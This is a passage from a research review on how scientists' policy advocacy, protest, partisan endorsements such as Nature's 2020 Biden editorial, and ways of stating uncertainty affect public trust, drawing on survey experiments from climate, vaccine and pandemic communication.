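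When scientists give advice, people also pay attention to how they behave. Attari and colleagues (2016) found that a climate researcher's credibility dropped sharply when readers learned of his allegedly high carbon footprint, and that readers became less inclined to cut their own energy use. In a later experiment (2019), a large footprint also reduced support for the policies the researcher advocated. Van Sebille and colleagues summarise both studies and link them to the idea that audiences support scientists who follow their own advice.

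Here credibility and willingness to act changed together, which they often do not. The harm came from the scientist's conduct, though, not from his giving advice. A recommendation may make that conduct relevant. Few readers would care whether an engineer who reports only a dam's corrosion rates lives below it, but they might care a great deal if she told them to move and stayed there herself.

### Garden tiles in the Netherlands

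The Dutch experiment by van Sebille and colleagues is the most recent direct comparison of a scientist who informs with one who advises. It used an article on gardens from KlimaatHelpdesk, a Dutch website where scientists answer questions from the public. For the neutral version, the researchers shortened the article to 331 words and attributed it to an invented professor, Ben van Weel. The advocating version had 425 words and contained lines such as "get rid of those garden tiles!" In it, the professor also said that the government should do more to encourage green gardens, and suggested financial aid.

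Ipsos I&O, a Dutch polling company, ran the survey in January 2025 with a panel that resembled the adult population. The researchers had predicted that readers would find the two versions of the professor equally credible. They also gave half the readers of each text a bar chart and the other half a photograph to test whether a scientific picture would raise credibility, and it did not.

The advocate's small lead was significant only when the researchers ignored the pictures and pooled the readers by text. Pooling was reasonable, since the pictures made no difference and the study was mainly about the text. But because the effect was so small, the study is much better evidence against a sizeable loss of credibility than for a reliable gain.

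The advocating text raised ratings of the scientist's intelligence, honesty, sensitivity and concern for society. The last two belong to goodwill, so readers seem to have warmed to him more than they came to see him as an expert. They may have been responding to his story about his own garden as much as to his advice. He had removed his tiles and built a wadi, a hollow that collects rainwater, and Attari's work suggests that following his own advice in this way would help.

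The two texts also differed less than their labels suggest. Both had the headline "Removing all tiles from Dutch gardens is good for climate", so the neutral professor's readers could easily guess what he wanted them to do. The advocate stated the recommendation cheerfully, but fewer than 40 per cent of his readers agreed that his personal views had shaped the text.

How readers rated the advocate against the neutral professor also varied with their concern about climate change, which the researchers calculated from three questions asked before the reading. Less concerned readers rated the advocate less credible than the neutral professor, and more concerned readers rated him more credible (p = 0.029 for the difference in pattern). The researchers found no such pattern for general trust in science. They call the polarising effect small and warn that it may not come from the advocacy itself.

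Even a small effect of this kind makes the average depend on who takes part. Suppose advocacy raised a scientist's rating by 0.3 among worried readers and lowered it by 0.2 among the rest. The average would rise by 0.15 in a country where 70 per cent of people were worried, but it would not change in one where 40 per cent were. The Dutch respondents were a sympathetic audience, averaging 4.9 out of seven on concern. They read about patios, and the researchers recommend repeating the experiment with a more controversial topic.

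The advocating text also did not clearly make people want to change their gardens. The only significant difference was between the advocate's text with the photograph and the neutral text with the chart, among people whose gardens were already mostly green. Among people with mostly tiled gardens, who had the most to change, the neutral text seemed to do slightly better, but the difference could be due to chance. These groups were small because the researchers counted only people with gardens.

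The team later presented the work at a conference under the title *A little bit of activism increases trust in climate scientists* (2026). The title goes further than the data. The survey measured the credibility of one invented author, not of climate scientists in general, and telling people to remove their patio tiles is a very mild kind of activism.

### From advice to protest

Scientists who join protests go beyond recommending a policy, and there is better evidence that this lowers their credibility. Thürmer, Braid and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists' activism*, asked Americans to read profiles of two environmental scientists, one of them an activist. In the first study, with 491 people, the activist attended rallies and wrote to politicians, while the other gave public lectures and talked to the media. People rated the activist slightly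 less competent and more hypocritical, but no less persuasive. The difference in competence was probably about 0.15 standard deviations, the figure the researchers used to plan their second study.

The second study, with 636 people, described a scientist whom police had arrested for helping to block trains carrying gas or plastic goods. Readers thought this scientist less competent and more hypocritical than one who only taught and did research. They also trusted other scientists in the same field less, which is what critics of advocacy fear.

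These studies were better able to detect small losses of credibility than Kotcher's or Beall's, because every participant rated both scientists, so differences in how generously people use a scale mattered less. But reading the two profiles together may have made the contrast more obvious than in ordinary life. In the first study, the scientists also differed in more than whether they protested. The activist said that the research was "closely aligned to my personal passions and my politics", while the other scientist claimed to speak "as a neutral expert". Some of the loss may come from mixing research and politics so openly, which would fit what Elliott's participants disliked.

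*Out of the labs and into the streets* (Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron, 2025) reports an experiment with 2,856 Americans that described a protest against oil and gas drilling, which a scientist either endorsed or joined. Joining the protest did not reduce the credibility of the scientist, or of environmental scientists in general, compared with endorsing it. As Thürmer and colleagues point out, however, the scientist had taken a stand in both cases. The result is compatible with the other studies if scientists lose most of the credibility by taking a stand and little more by joining a protest. The scientist's support for the protest also failed to reduce public support for drilling.

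Friedman (2024), however, found that college students worried more about climate change after reading about a scientist who was an activist, and more still if police had arrested the scientist. They did not consider the activist less competent or credible. According to Thürmer and colleagues, the students leaned left and strongly supported environmental action, so they were the kind of audience most likely to admire such a scientist. An arrest might persuade them that the danger is serious but make someone else think the scientist is a fanatic.

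### How far "no harm" holds

Finnerty, Sachisthal and colleagues (2026), in *Climate advocacy and activism by scientists*, reviewed research on all these kinds of advocacy. According to Lancaster University's *Insight into scientific advocacy on climate change*, they found no consistent evidence that advocacy strengthens or undermines credibility, and the effects that did appear were modest. That is fair on average, but some kinds of advice are more likely to reduce credibility than others.

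A scientist who calls for action in general, or backs a remedy that most people like, risks little of her own credibility. None of the experiments that measured the speaker's credibility found a loss from such advice, and Beall's and van Sebille's found small gains. Palm's result is a reason to be more cautious about trust in the scientist's field, especially when the advice concerns how readers live.

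Recommending a contested policy sometimes makes a scientist less credible. Scientists lost credibility when they recommended nuclear plants or compulsory flu shots, but not when they recommended limits on coal emissions or coastal development. The best guess is that the effect depends on whether readers expect to bear the burden themselves or suspect an ulterior motive. The evidence covers only a handful of policies, nearly all tested on Americans who read a single short text with no opposing argument.

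A much larger planned experiment will help only indirectly, because it does not directly compare the same scientist with and without a policy recommendation. Pfänder and colleagues registered their plans in April 2026, before collecting any data, and had not reported results by early December. They intend to test 20 ways of raising trust in climate scientists on 22,000 Americans, with 1,000 people for each and 2,000 in a comparison group. The study should have about a 94 per cent chance of detecting a change of 0.15 of a standard deviation, and will follow up on the most successful messages a week later. The messages include explanations of peer review, conversations with AI chatbots and an interview in which van Sebille talks about the harm he wants to prevent.

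It is also unclear what a scientist should do about people who doubt the danger. The Dutch results suggest that they would find her more credible if she didn't recommend a policy. But conservatives in Kotcher's study rated Wilson lower even when he recommended no policy, so avoiding recommendations may win back only a little of their trust.

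## Experiments on scientists who take a political side

Scientists who support a party or candidate lose much more trust than those who recommend a policy, mostly among people on the other side. The best evidence comes from October 2020, when the journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for US president and criticised Donald Trump's handling of the pandemic.

### A journal endorses a candidate

Zhang (2023), in *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, tested how people react to learning of *Nature*'s political endorsement. In the summer of 2021, he showed about half of 4,260 American adults a summary of it, with a screenshot. The rest read that *Nature* had redesigned its website and print edition.

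Trump supporters who read about the endorsement rated *Nature* 0.85 of a standard deviation lower for being well informed and 0.63 lower for being unbiased. By comparison, the fictional Dr. Wilson's rating fell by about a quarter of a standard deviation when he called for compulsory flu shots. Biden supporters rated the journal 0.11 higher for being well informed, and their small increase in ratings for being unbiased could be due to chance. In an audience split evenly between the two camps, the average rating for being well informed would fall by about 0.37.

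The rating for knowledge fell further than the rating for bias, which is odd because an endorsement is weak evidence of how much the editors know. Some Trump supporters may have used both questions to express annoyance. Zhang therefore also let respondents ask for easy-to-read articles on how well vaccines worked against new variants of the coronavirus, at a time when the Delta variant was spreading. They could choose *Nature*, the Mayo Clinic (a large American hospital group), news websites, any combination, or nothing. Among Trump supporters who had not heard of the endorsement, 37.1 per cent asked for *Nature*'s articles. Among those who had, the figure was 14.2 percentage points lower.

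So the annoyance affected what people did, at least within the survey. But the figure measures demand for *Nature*, and a Trump supporter who picked the Mayo Clinic instead may have learned just as much about vaccines.

The endorsement had smaller effects on the other outcomes. Trump supporters' trust that American scientists in general are informed fell by 0.13 of a standard deviation, and their trust that scientists are unbiased fell by 0.16. *A Reproduction of "Political Endorsement by Nature and Trust in Scientific Expertise"* (Papadopoulos, Karatzas and Martin, 2024) reanalysed the data and confirmed the loss of trust in *Nature*, but found weaker evidence of a loss for scientists in general. Zhang also reminded people of the endorsement and then showed them a statement, attributed to *Nature*, that 97 per cent of climate scientists agree on human-caused climate change. Trump supporters'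 belief in climate change did not detectably fall. But most Americans had heard plenty about climate change by 2021, and a journal might have more trouble warning people who had just lost trust in it about a danger they had never heard of.

*Presidential candidate endorsements by scientific journals decrease trust in science* (Syropoulos and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence of damage to science as a whole, from three experiments with 6,281 people. According to Pielke's *The Price of Partisan Advocacy by Science Institutions*, all participants read a neutral account of a journal's history, and some also read excerpts from what the journal had published about the 2020 or 2024 presidential candidates. Those who read the excerpts trusted science less as an institution and were more likely to think that scientists' personal values shape their findings. Moderates as well as conservatives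 lost trust, while liberals barely reacted. Losing the trust of moderates matters more than losing that of committed opponents, who trusted scientists less to begin with.

The researchers had reported early results in 2020. According to The Conversation's *When scientific journals take sides during an election*, people's stated willingness to follow COVID-19 advice, such as wearing a mask, fell along with trust in science. That link is indirect, and what people say about masks in a survey is weak evidence of whether they wear them.

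### Politics on a scientist's profile

Most scientists who take a political side do so in their own names, often online. Alabrese, Capozza and Garg (2024), in *Politicized Scientists*, used language models to classify the Twitter posts of 97,737 American academics from 2016 to 2022. They found that 44 per cent had taken a position at least once on abortion, climate action, immigration, income redistribution or racial equality, compared with 7 per cent of American Twitter users in general.

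They then asked 1,704 Americans to rate the credibility of five invented scientists from 0 to 10, and repeated the experiment with about 2,000 others. Each profile gave the scientist's sex, field, rank and university, all assigned at random, followed by a short Twitter biography and one post. One scientist was neutral and posted about the anniversary of Albert Einstein's American visa. The table shows how credible readers found the other four compared with that scientist.

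| Profile | Content of the post | All readers | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong Democrat | Praises Greta Thunberg's arrest and urges others to risk arrest | -11% | about the same | -26% |
| Moderate Democrat | Reports that Exxon's researchers forecast global warming accurately while the company cast doubt on it | -7% | about the same | -16% |
| Moderate Republican | Complains that the left's "wokeness" has pushed the writer to the right | -9% | -18% | +3% |
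| Strong Republican | Attacks supporters of abortion, including Biden | -39% | -60% | -12% |

Readers rated the neutral scientist highest on average, and ratings fell further the more strongly Republican or Democratic the post was. Their willingness to read an opinion piece by the scientist followed the same pattern, falling by 42 per cent for the strong Republican and 10.7 per cent for the strong Democrat.

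The experiment does not show that the public punishes Republican scientists three or four times as harshly as Democratic ones. The gap is more likely to come from the posts than from the sample, which had more Democrats than Republicans. With equal numbers, the penalties would still be roughly 36 per cent for the strong Republican and 13 per cent for the strong Democrat. Only the strong Republican's biography names a party, and it adds a religious hashtag. The strong Republican's post also attacks Biden by name, while the strong Democrat never mentions a party. A separate group of 98 people usually matched each profile to its intended label, so the labels were recognisable, but the two extremes may not have been equally extreme.

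The moderate Democrat's post is also close to ordinary science communication. It reports a published finding about an oil company, yet Republicans rated the scientist 16 per cent less credible. Alabrese and colleagues looked at this more directly in a second task, in which each person saw one economist who posted either about game theory or about a study linking hostile immigration policies to worse health among migrants. Republicans found the economist with the migration study 12 per cent less credible than the game theorist. Adding "advocate for equality" to the migration economist's biography lowered their rating by another 5 per cent, while adding "proud patriot" raised it by about 5 per cent. Democrats rated the migration economist 8.6 per cent more credible than the game theorist, but that advantage disappeared when the biography read "proud patriot".

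Fewer than 200 Republicans saw each version, so the 5 per cent differences between versions may be partly chance. Still, the finding seems to have hurt the economist's credibility among Republicans more than the hint of political identity did. A scientist who never mentions politics can also lose credibility with these readers by publishing a result they dislike.

The researchers also showed three biographies, without posts, to 135 journalists from several countries. The journalists rated the strong Republican 33 per cent less credible than the neutral scientist, and were 40 per cent less willing to put an opinion piece by the Republican in a newsletter. They rated the strong Democrat only 5 per cent lower, a difference that could be due to chance. About 62 per cent of the journalists were liberal, and the conservatives among them rated the Democrat 18 to 28 per cent lower. This matters because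 journalists help decide which scientists the public hears from.

Alabrese and colleagues also asked 128 scientists to guess the size of the effect, with a small bonus for a correct guess. They told the scientists that the public gave an average rating of 7.2 out of 10 to those who kept politics off social media. The scientists expected those who posted about politics to lose 30 per cent, but the measured average loss was 16.6 per cent. They also thought it acceptable to give political opinions on subjects within their expertise but not outside it. The public did not clearly share this view, as readers were no more forgiving when the scientist's field matched the topic of the post, although the researchers did not design the experiment to test this. A 2025 version of the paper adds a second survey of scientists, who also saw benefits in political expression.

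### Insults and marches

Taking a side often means attacking the other one, and an attack can reduce trust in the speaker whatever its politics. König and Jucks (2019) found that people trusted participants in debates about health research more, and considered their information more credible, when the participants used neutral language such as "a series of methodological mistakes" than when they made the same criticism by calling the mistakes "really dumb".

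*Does being a jerk work?* (Yuan, Besley and Lou, 2018) noted that many scientists communicate aggressively, although researchers knew little about the effects. *Talking aggressively about GMOs?* (Yuan and Besley, 2018) reported two further experiments, with 229 and 268 people. When a scientist wrote aggressively about genetically modified organisms, readers liked the scientist less and thought the message was worse. Liking is only loosely related to credibility as the advocacy experiments measure it, but an insult seems to damage both.

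In *It's Global Warming, Stupid*, Yuan tested two explanations for readers' reactions to aggressive scientists by having 423 people read a blog debate about climate change. A more aggressive style aroused more reactance (the urge to resist pressure) and violated more readers' expectations of how a scientist should write. In theory, though, an insult aimed at someone else should not arouse reactance unless readers identify with the target or feel pushed to agree. In *Call them COVIDiots*, Chu, Yuan and Liu (2021) found that aggressive messages about COVID-19 also violated expectations, but how people interpreted this depended on how close they felt to the speaker. An insult that puts off strangers may therefore do less harm among people who already feel close to the speaker.

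On these results, an angry scientist who supports no party may still lose credibility, and a polite partisan probably loses less than a rude one. The strong Republican profile in the Alabrese experiment combined partisanship with a harsh attack, so some of its 39 per cent penalty may be due to its tone. The Conversation's *Calling it a war on science has consequences* argues that a politician who insults an opponent has until the next election to win back supporters, while science needs broad support all the time.

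More than a million people around the world joined March for Science rallies in April 2017, and over 100 scientific organisations endorsed the march. The organisers called it political but not partisan. Pielke calls it "stealth partisan advocacy", citing a survey of marchers in three places in which 72 per cent of the 110 scientists were Democrats and one was a Republican. That seems too harsh on the individual marchers, since a crowd can lean heavily to one side without hiding anything. But a conservative watching the march could easily have drawn the same conclusion as Pielke.

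Matthew Motta's 2018 study compared Americans' attitudes towards scientists around the time of the March for Science. Liberals' attitudes became more positive and conservatives' became more negative. The study was not a randomized experiment, and Trump's first months in office gave both sides other reasons to change their minds. The pattern matches the experiments, except that liberals seem to have warmed to scientists more clearly after the march than Biden supporters warmed to *Nature* after reading about its endorsement of him.

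### Why a party costs more than a policy

Zhang explains the contrast with Kotcher's mild results with Donner's scale from factual to normative statements. Kotcher's scientist recommended policies, while *Nature* recommended a political tactic, voting for Biden, which is closer to the normative end. This is reasonable, but it does not explain why Biden and Trump supporters reacted so differently to the same editorial, since its position on the scale was the same for both.

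Group loyalty explains that better. Someone who dislikes a coal regulation can still think the scientist who wants it is on her side in other ways, but an endorsement tells her which side the scientist is on. *Endorsements vs. information* offers a useful comparison because it kept the recommendation the same and changed the speaker. It reports that in October 2020, telling Americans that Trump endorsed a COVID-19 vaccine lowered their intention to get one by about 9 percentage points on average and widened the gap between the parties. An endorsement by Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known infectious disease expert, raised it by 5.5 points, with no difference between the parties. Although the subject was contested, people at that stage seem to have taken Fauci's endorsement as a doctor's advice.

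Trump supporters also seem to have learned something about *Nature* from the endorsement. Before showing either message, Zhang asked people how likely they thought it was that the journal had endorsed a candidate. Trust fell two to three times as much among Trump supporters who thought it very unlikely as among those who were sure it had. If the message had only put people in a partisan mood, their earlier expectations should have made little difference. In the worked example above, the surprised readers moved *Nature* from the neutral row of the table towards the advocate's row, where the others had already put it.

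Differences in method explain some of the contrast. Zhang asked directly about bias and Kotcher did not. But the largest loss Zhang found was in how well informed people thought the journal was, and Kotcher's questions about expertise and intelligence would probably have detected a loss of that size. Readers in the Alabrese experiment also knew almost nothing about the scientist beyond the biography and the post, so politics may have affected their judgment more than it would for a scientist whose work they had followed for years.

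Pielke adds that an institution has more to lose than a person by taking a political side. He defends individual scientists' right to speak politically, and does so himself, but argues that a journal or national academy draws its authority from serving everyone. This is plausible and may explain why the effect of *Nature*'s endorsement extended to other scientists. No experiment has yet compared the same endorsement from a journal and from one of its authors.

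### Whether silence is safer

The editors who spoke out in 2020 knew about the risk. Times Higher Education's *Top US science journals risk reputations to battle Trump* (2020) reports that academics at the journals said they would have preferred to stay out of the election, but felt that the administration's hostility to science and its handling of the pandemic left them no choice. They argue that staying neutral when one party attacks science itself leaves the attack unanswered, which could do far more harm than a fall in a trust score.

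The experiments do not refute this, because none of them measured the harm done by staying silent. Zhang's comparison group read about a website redesign, not about a journal saying nothing while a government misrepresented its findings. A fairer test would tell all participants about the misrepresentation, then vary whether the journal ignores it, corrects it without mentioning the election, or endorses the other candidate. Zhang suggests testing whether the same criticism of Trump would have done as much damage without the endorsement.

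Altenmüller, Wingen and Schulte (2024), in *Explaining Polarized Trust in Scientists*, found that people across the political spectrum hold stereotypes about scientists' politics, such as that they are liberal, and that these stereotypes affect whom they trust. Scientists who stay quiet about politics may therefore not look neutral, and may already have lost some credibility. Alabrese and colleagues add that if scientists keep quiet because they expect a credibility penalty, public debate loses what they know. Their survey suggests that scientists overestimate the penalty.

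The weakness in the editors' case is that the endorsement seems to have achieved so little. Zhang asked which candidate would have handled the pandemic better and which made better use of scientific knowledge, both points the editorial had argued, and found no clear change among either candidate's supporters. Editors may have other reasons to endorse, including conscience, but if they aimed to change votes, they lost a good deal of trust and gained almost nothing. *Science shouldn't be political* similarly concludes that scientists should stay out of politics except in rare cases where the benefit to science exceeds the loss of trust. A journal could answer most of the attack by correcting a politician's false claim in detail without endorsing a candidate. It would probably lose less trust that way, though Republicans' lower ratings of the migration economist suggest that it would still lose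 some.

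## Experiments on certainty, mostly from vaccines and the pandemic

A scientist who recommends nothing and supports no party still has to decide how sure to sound. People may think she doesn't know her subject if she admits doubt, but if she hides it and turns out to be wrong, they may trust her less than if she had admitted it. Many of the experiments on these two risks date from the COVID-19 pandemic, when governments had to announce vaccines before anyone knew exactly how well they worked.

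Experts can admit doubt in several ways. They can give a range ("The vaccine is 50 to 70 per cent effective"), report a disagreement ("Some experts say it works and others say it doesn't"), or speak vaguely, without indicating how much doubt there is ("It may not work for everyone"). Experimenters have often called all of these "uncertainty", which is one reason their results seemed for years to contradict one another.

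### Ranges and vague words

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) gives the clearest comparison of uncertainty expressed in numbers with uncertainty expressed in vague words. In four online experiments, 4,249 people read short texts on subjects such as British unemployment, migration and the number of tigers left in India. One version of the unemployment text gave only the figure 1,484,000. Another added a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third added only that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". The table shows how much each addition changed readers' answers across all four experiments, in standard deviations.

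| Addition to the figure | How uncertain the figure seemed | Trust in the figure | Trust in its source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical range | +0.43 | -0.15 | -0.03 |
| Vague statement | +0.88 | -0.55 | -0.21 |

People can reasonably trust a figure less when they learn it is imprecise, so only the last column shows a penalty for honesty about uncertainty. Giving a range barely reduced trust in the source. The vague statement reduced it nearly as much as calling for compulsory flu shots reduced trust in the fictional Dr. Wilson.

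In one experiment, halving or doubling the width of the range made little difference to how uncertain people thought the figure was. The word "estimated" had no detectable effect on trust, apparently because readers didn't take it as a sign of doubt.

The team also ran a test on the BBC News website in October 2019. The 1,531 participants read a real article that gave the unemployment rate as 3.9%, as "an estimated 3.9%", or with a range from 3.7% to 4.1%. The range made the rate seem less certain, but readers trusted the rate and the statisticians just as much. Scimex's *Numbers speak louder than words when communicating uncertainty in statistics* reports a similar pattern among more than 10,000 people in 12 countries who read COVID-19 statistics. A range slightly lowered their trust in the numbers but not in the source, while a vague statement of uncertainty lowered both.

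Stedtnitz, Szewach and Johns, in *Public reactions to communication of uncertainty*, suggest that giving a range implies some control over the uncertainty. Someone who can put limits on her error seems to know her subject better than someone who only admits she might be wrong.

*Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a review of earlier work, reports that in several studies 25 to 49 per cent of participants took a numerical range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8 to 20 per cent took it as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence.

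Most of these figures also describe the present. The unemployed have been counted, however imperfectly, but the number of dams that will fail in the next ten years can only be predicted. People may be less tolerant of doubt about the future, which they have to act on.

### Disagreement among experts

In *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication*, Gustafson and Rice (2020) sorted 68 experiments with nearly 39,000 participants by the kind of uncertainty they tested. Disagreement among experts or between studies accounted for most of the harm to credibility and belief, and it never had a positive effect. Ranges and probabilities had positive effects or no effect. Statements that knowledge was incomplete, such as "much remains unknown", had mixed results.

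*Conflictive Uncertainty*, published in 2025, reports experiments in which people judged information about how well a medicine worked. They rated sources that contradicted one another about half a standard deviation less credible than sources whose information was merely ambiguous. The difference was about as large when the sources were doctors.

The findings of a newer review, *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025), partly conflict with Gustafson and Rice's on ranges. It combined the results of 43 articles. Uncertainty about quantities made people's attitudes slightly more negative, by 0.15 of a standard deviation, and disagreement by 0.12, but neither changed how credible people found the communication. Gustafson and Rice had counted how many experiments found a significant effect, a method that easily misses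 effects this small. A scientist who gives a range may keep her credibility but persuade people a little less.

The best summary of research on trust in the speaker is *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026). Across 28 studies, admitting uncertainty had no overall effect on trust, and 23 of the studies found no effect. The result was the same in the seven studies without major flaws in method. Dries and colleagues criticize the research because some comparison texts expressed certainty while others left the uncertainty out, and because most studies used invented speakers. Studies are also hard to compare because researchers measure uncertainty in many ways. *The measurement of uncertainty in science communication* (2026) found 68 measures in 58 studies.

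Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, found that the better the evidence fitted people's existing beliefs, the more trust a speaker lost by admitting uncertainty about it. A resident who already thinks the dam is dangerous may hear "4 to 8 per cent" as the engineer losing her nerve, while one who thinks it is safe may hear it as fairness. If so, followers' praise for a scientist's bluntness is a poor guide to how she should speak to everyone else.

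### Openness about a vaccine's faults

Michael Bang Petersen and colleagues (2021) tested openness about bad news, which is related to uncertainty but distinct from it. Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects* describes their experiments with more than 13,000 people, half Danish and half American. Participants read about a hypothetical COVID-19 vaccine. Some descriptions stated its faults, such as being less safe or less effective than a flu vaccine. Others offered vague reassurance, calling it "sufficiently effective" with "acceptable" side effects.

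Openness about the vaccine's faults made people less willing to have it but raised their trust in the health authorities. Stedtnitz and colleagues point out that it reduced willingness barely more than vague reassurance did, so the authorities would have gained little by being evasive. People who learn that a vaccine is worse than they thought should want it somewhat less, so the drop in willingness isn't necessarily a failure of communication.

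Kelp and colleagues (2022) concluded from an experiment that expressing uncertainty made people less willing to have a vaccine, especially those who were already reluctant. But as Stedtnitz and colleagues point out, the more certain message gave precise and very high success rates, including "100% effective" against severe illness, while the uncertain one gave no numbers. Readers of the uncertain message may have disliked its vagueness, or thought that the vaccine it described was worse.

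Stedtnitz and colleagues therefore kept the central figure the same. On 22 December 2020 they told British adults either that a vaccine was 90 per cent effective or that 2 people in 10,000 would develop serious side effects. Some people also saw a range, of 83 to 97 per cent effective or 1 to 6 people in 10,000, and others saw the range with an explanation of why nobody could give an exact figure. Neither addition made people less willing to have the vaccine. Reading about serious side effects lowered willingness by between 0.5 and 0.7 of a point on a seven-point scale, compared with receiving no information, and the drop was no larger with a range than without.

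Stating uncertainty can still weaken support for action in other settings. *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults' Understanding* reports that people in trials in Norway and the United States were less likely to say they would wear glasses to protect themselves from COVID-19 if they learned how uncertain the evidence was. However, Joslyn and LeClerc (2012), whom Stedtnitz and colleagues cite, found that when weather forecasts stated their uncertainty, people took more precautions when they were needed and fewer when they weren't.

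### When the first announcement proves wrong

To find out whether overclaiming costs more later, some experiments added a second stage, in which new information contradicts the first announcement.

Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022), in *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, asked 328 British adults in November 2020 to imagine a government representative announcing a vaccine. In the certain version, he said it was 60 per cent effective and "will significantly drive down the infection rate". In the uncertain version, he said it was between 50 and 70 per cent effective, explained that the data didn't allow a more precise figure, and said it would "hopefully" reduce infections. Everyone then read that, according to the most reliable research, the figure was nearer to 40 per cent.

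People trusted the two versions of the representative equally after the announcement. After the contradiction, trust fell in both groups, but it ended up 0.34 standard deviations lower for the certain representative than for the uncertain one. Willingness to have the vaccine also fell further in the group that heard the certain announcement. The uncertain representative was also wrong, because the new figure was outside the range he had given. People may have forgiven him more readily because he admitted that "there might be some things we don't know yet", as well as because he gave a range.

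The experiment by Stedtnitz and colleagues had a similar second stage, with bad news that fell just inside the range. Participants learned that the vaccine was only 83 per cent effective. Those who had seen the range were then more willing to have it, by 0.28 of a point on the seven-point scale, than those who had seen only the figure of 90 per cent. In the single-figure group, 80 per cent said the vaccine was a little less effective than they had expected, compared with 59 per cent of those who had seen the range. The benefit of giving a range was weaker for safety, and the researchers didn't measure trust in the manufacturer.

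Batteux and colleagues also summarise studies from other fields. After a terrorist attack, people found intelligence forecasters who had admitted uncertainty beforehand more credible and less blameworthy. Investors had less trust in financial forecasters who had admitted no uncertainty and turned out to be wrong, but didn't withdraw their money. A study of geological forecasts found no evidence of a difference.

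Psychologists had found the same pattern among witnesses in court cases. Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues (2007) found that errors damaged the credibility of confident witnesses more than that of hesitant ones, so that after a mistake the hesitant witness could seem more credible. In a second pair of experiments (2008), people had to choose between two witnesses who disagreed about a car accident. They preferred the witness who seemed well calibrated, meaning that she was sure when she was right and unsure when she was wrong. In the experiments on advisers described earlier, Sah and colleagues likewise found that confidence helps until listeners can see that it was misplaced.

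Experts can sound confident without claiming certainty. Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons (2018) found that people preferred advisers who sounded confident but did not dislike advice given as a probability or a range. "I'm not sure, but I think it will fail" sounds hesitant, while "The chance of failure is one in five" can sound authoritative even though it leaves the outcome uncertain. This fits the difference van der Bles and colleagues found between ranges and vague words.

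### Projections and promises in the pandemic

Sarah Kreps and Doug Kriner, political scientists at Cornell University, found that overclaiming had a short-term benefit. They ran five experiments on more than 6,000 Americans in May and June 2020, when governments were using epidemic models to decide when to lift lockdowns. According to the university's press release, *Sensational COVID-19 communication erodes confidence in science* (2020), accounts that stressed the most alarming projections and ignored their uncertainty raised support for using the models by 21 per cent. Most of the increase came from people who knew less about science.

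The headline of the press release is misleading, because the experiment it describes found a gain. The worry was about what would happen when projections changed. Kreps and Kriner (2020) conclude more cautiously that reversals may reduce the gain or even lower trust in science. The 21 per cent also doesn't measure the effect of certainty alone, because the accounts were alarming as well.

*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* reports an experiment in which people expressed less trust in scientists in general after reading a range of future COVID-19 deaths than after reading a single number, contrary to the findings of van der Bles and colleagues. Ranges may reduce trust more in forecasts than in statistics about the present. This is one result, and two years of vaccine experiments mostly point the other way, but it is relevant to warnings because they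 are usually forecasts.

Real officials also overclaimed. In March 2021 Rochelle Walensky, then director of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, said in a television interview that vaccinated people do not carry the virus. Her agency softened the claim within days, and by that summer vaccinated people were catching and spreading the Delta variant.

The evidence about the harm such statements did is weak, because we can't compare the pandemic with one in which officials were more careful. *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports a survey of 763 people who were hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines. Almost 35 per cent said communication by scientists and politicians had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general. Of these, about 61 per cent felt key information was missing, including information about uncertainty and harms. But people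 who already distrusted a vaccine had good reason to blame the officials who promoted it, and the survey couldn't show whether better communication would have changed their minds.

Some evidence suggests that explaining a scientific reversal reduces the frustration it causes. *Media Representations of Science during the First Wave of the COVID-19 Pandemic*, a study of news and social media in Ireland, found that inconsistent scientific statements caused immediate frustration. Many articles tempered it by explaining that scientific knowledge is always open to revision.

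### One risk stated three ways

Suppose the dam engineer inspects a second, older dam and concludes that its gates have a 10 to 25 per cent chance of failing within ten years. She could write "The gates will fail within ten years", "The chance of failure within ten years is 10 to 25 per cent", or "We cannot rule out a failure within ten years." No experiment has compared these three sentences, so the predictions in the table are inferences from the studies above.

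| Statement | Trust in her at first | If ten years pass without a failure | If the gates fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| "will fail" | About the same as for the range, or a little higher | Large loss | Large gain |
| "10 to 25 per cent" | Little or no loss | Small loss, mostly among people who heard it as a prediction of failure | Some gain, and little blame |
| "cannot rule out" | Small loss, perhaps a fifth of a standard deviation | Little change | Possible blame for an inadequate warning |

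The statements also affect residents' belief in the danger differently. "Will" exaggerates it, and residents who believe her will overreact. "We cannot rule it out" is true whether the risk is one in a million or one in four, so residents have to guess the number. Worried residents will probably guess high and complacent ones low. Only the range lets the council compare the cost of new gates with the cost of a flood.

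If her estimate is right, the engineer who writes "will" has a 75 to 90 per cent chance of being wrong in public, which is too great a risk on the figures above. Giving a range lowered trust in the source by 0.03 of a standard deviation in the experiments by van der Bles and colleagues, while certainty lowered trust in Batteux's representative by 0.34 once the facts contradicted him. Dividing the first figure by the second suggests that certainty protects her reputation only if the chance of a contradiction is below about 9 per cent. The figures come from different experiments, and the first is too small to distinguish from zero, so the true threshold might be much lower or somewhat higher. Still, "will" is probably safe when an engineer is 99 per cent sure and reckless at 25 per cent.

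The range has the less admirable advantage of being almost impossible to refute. If she gave the same warning about ten dams and the true chance of failure for each was 10 per cent, there would be a 35 per cent probability that none of them failed. It would take 29 dams without a failure for that probability to drop below 5 per cent. A range therefore protects a careless forecaster almost as well as a careful one, so listeners have some reason to distrust ranges.

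### Forecasts that nobody can check

Batteux's participants learned within minutes that the representative was wrong, and the imagined scenario covered only a week. The engineer's forecast covers ten years, so she may have retired by the time anyone checks it.

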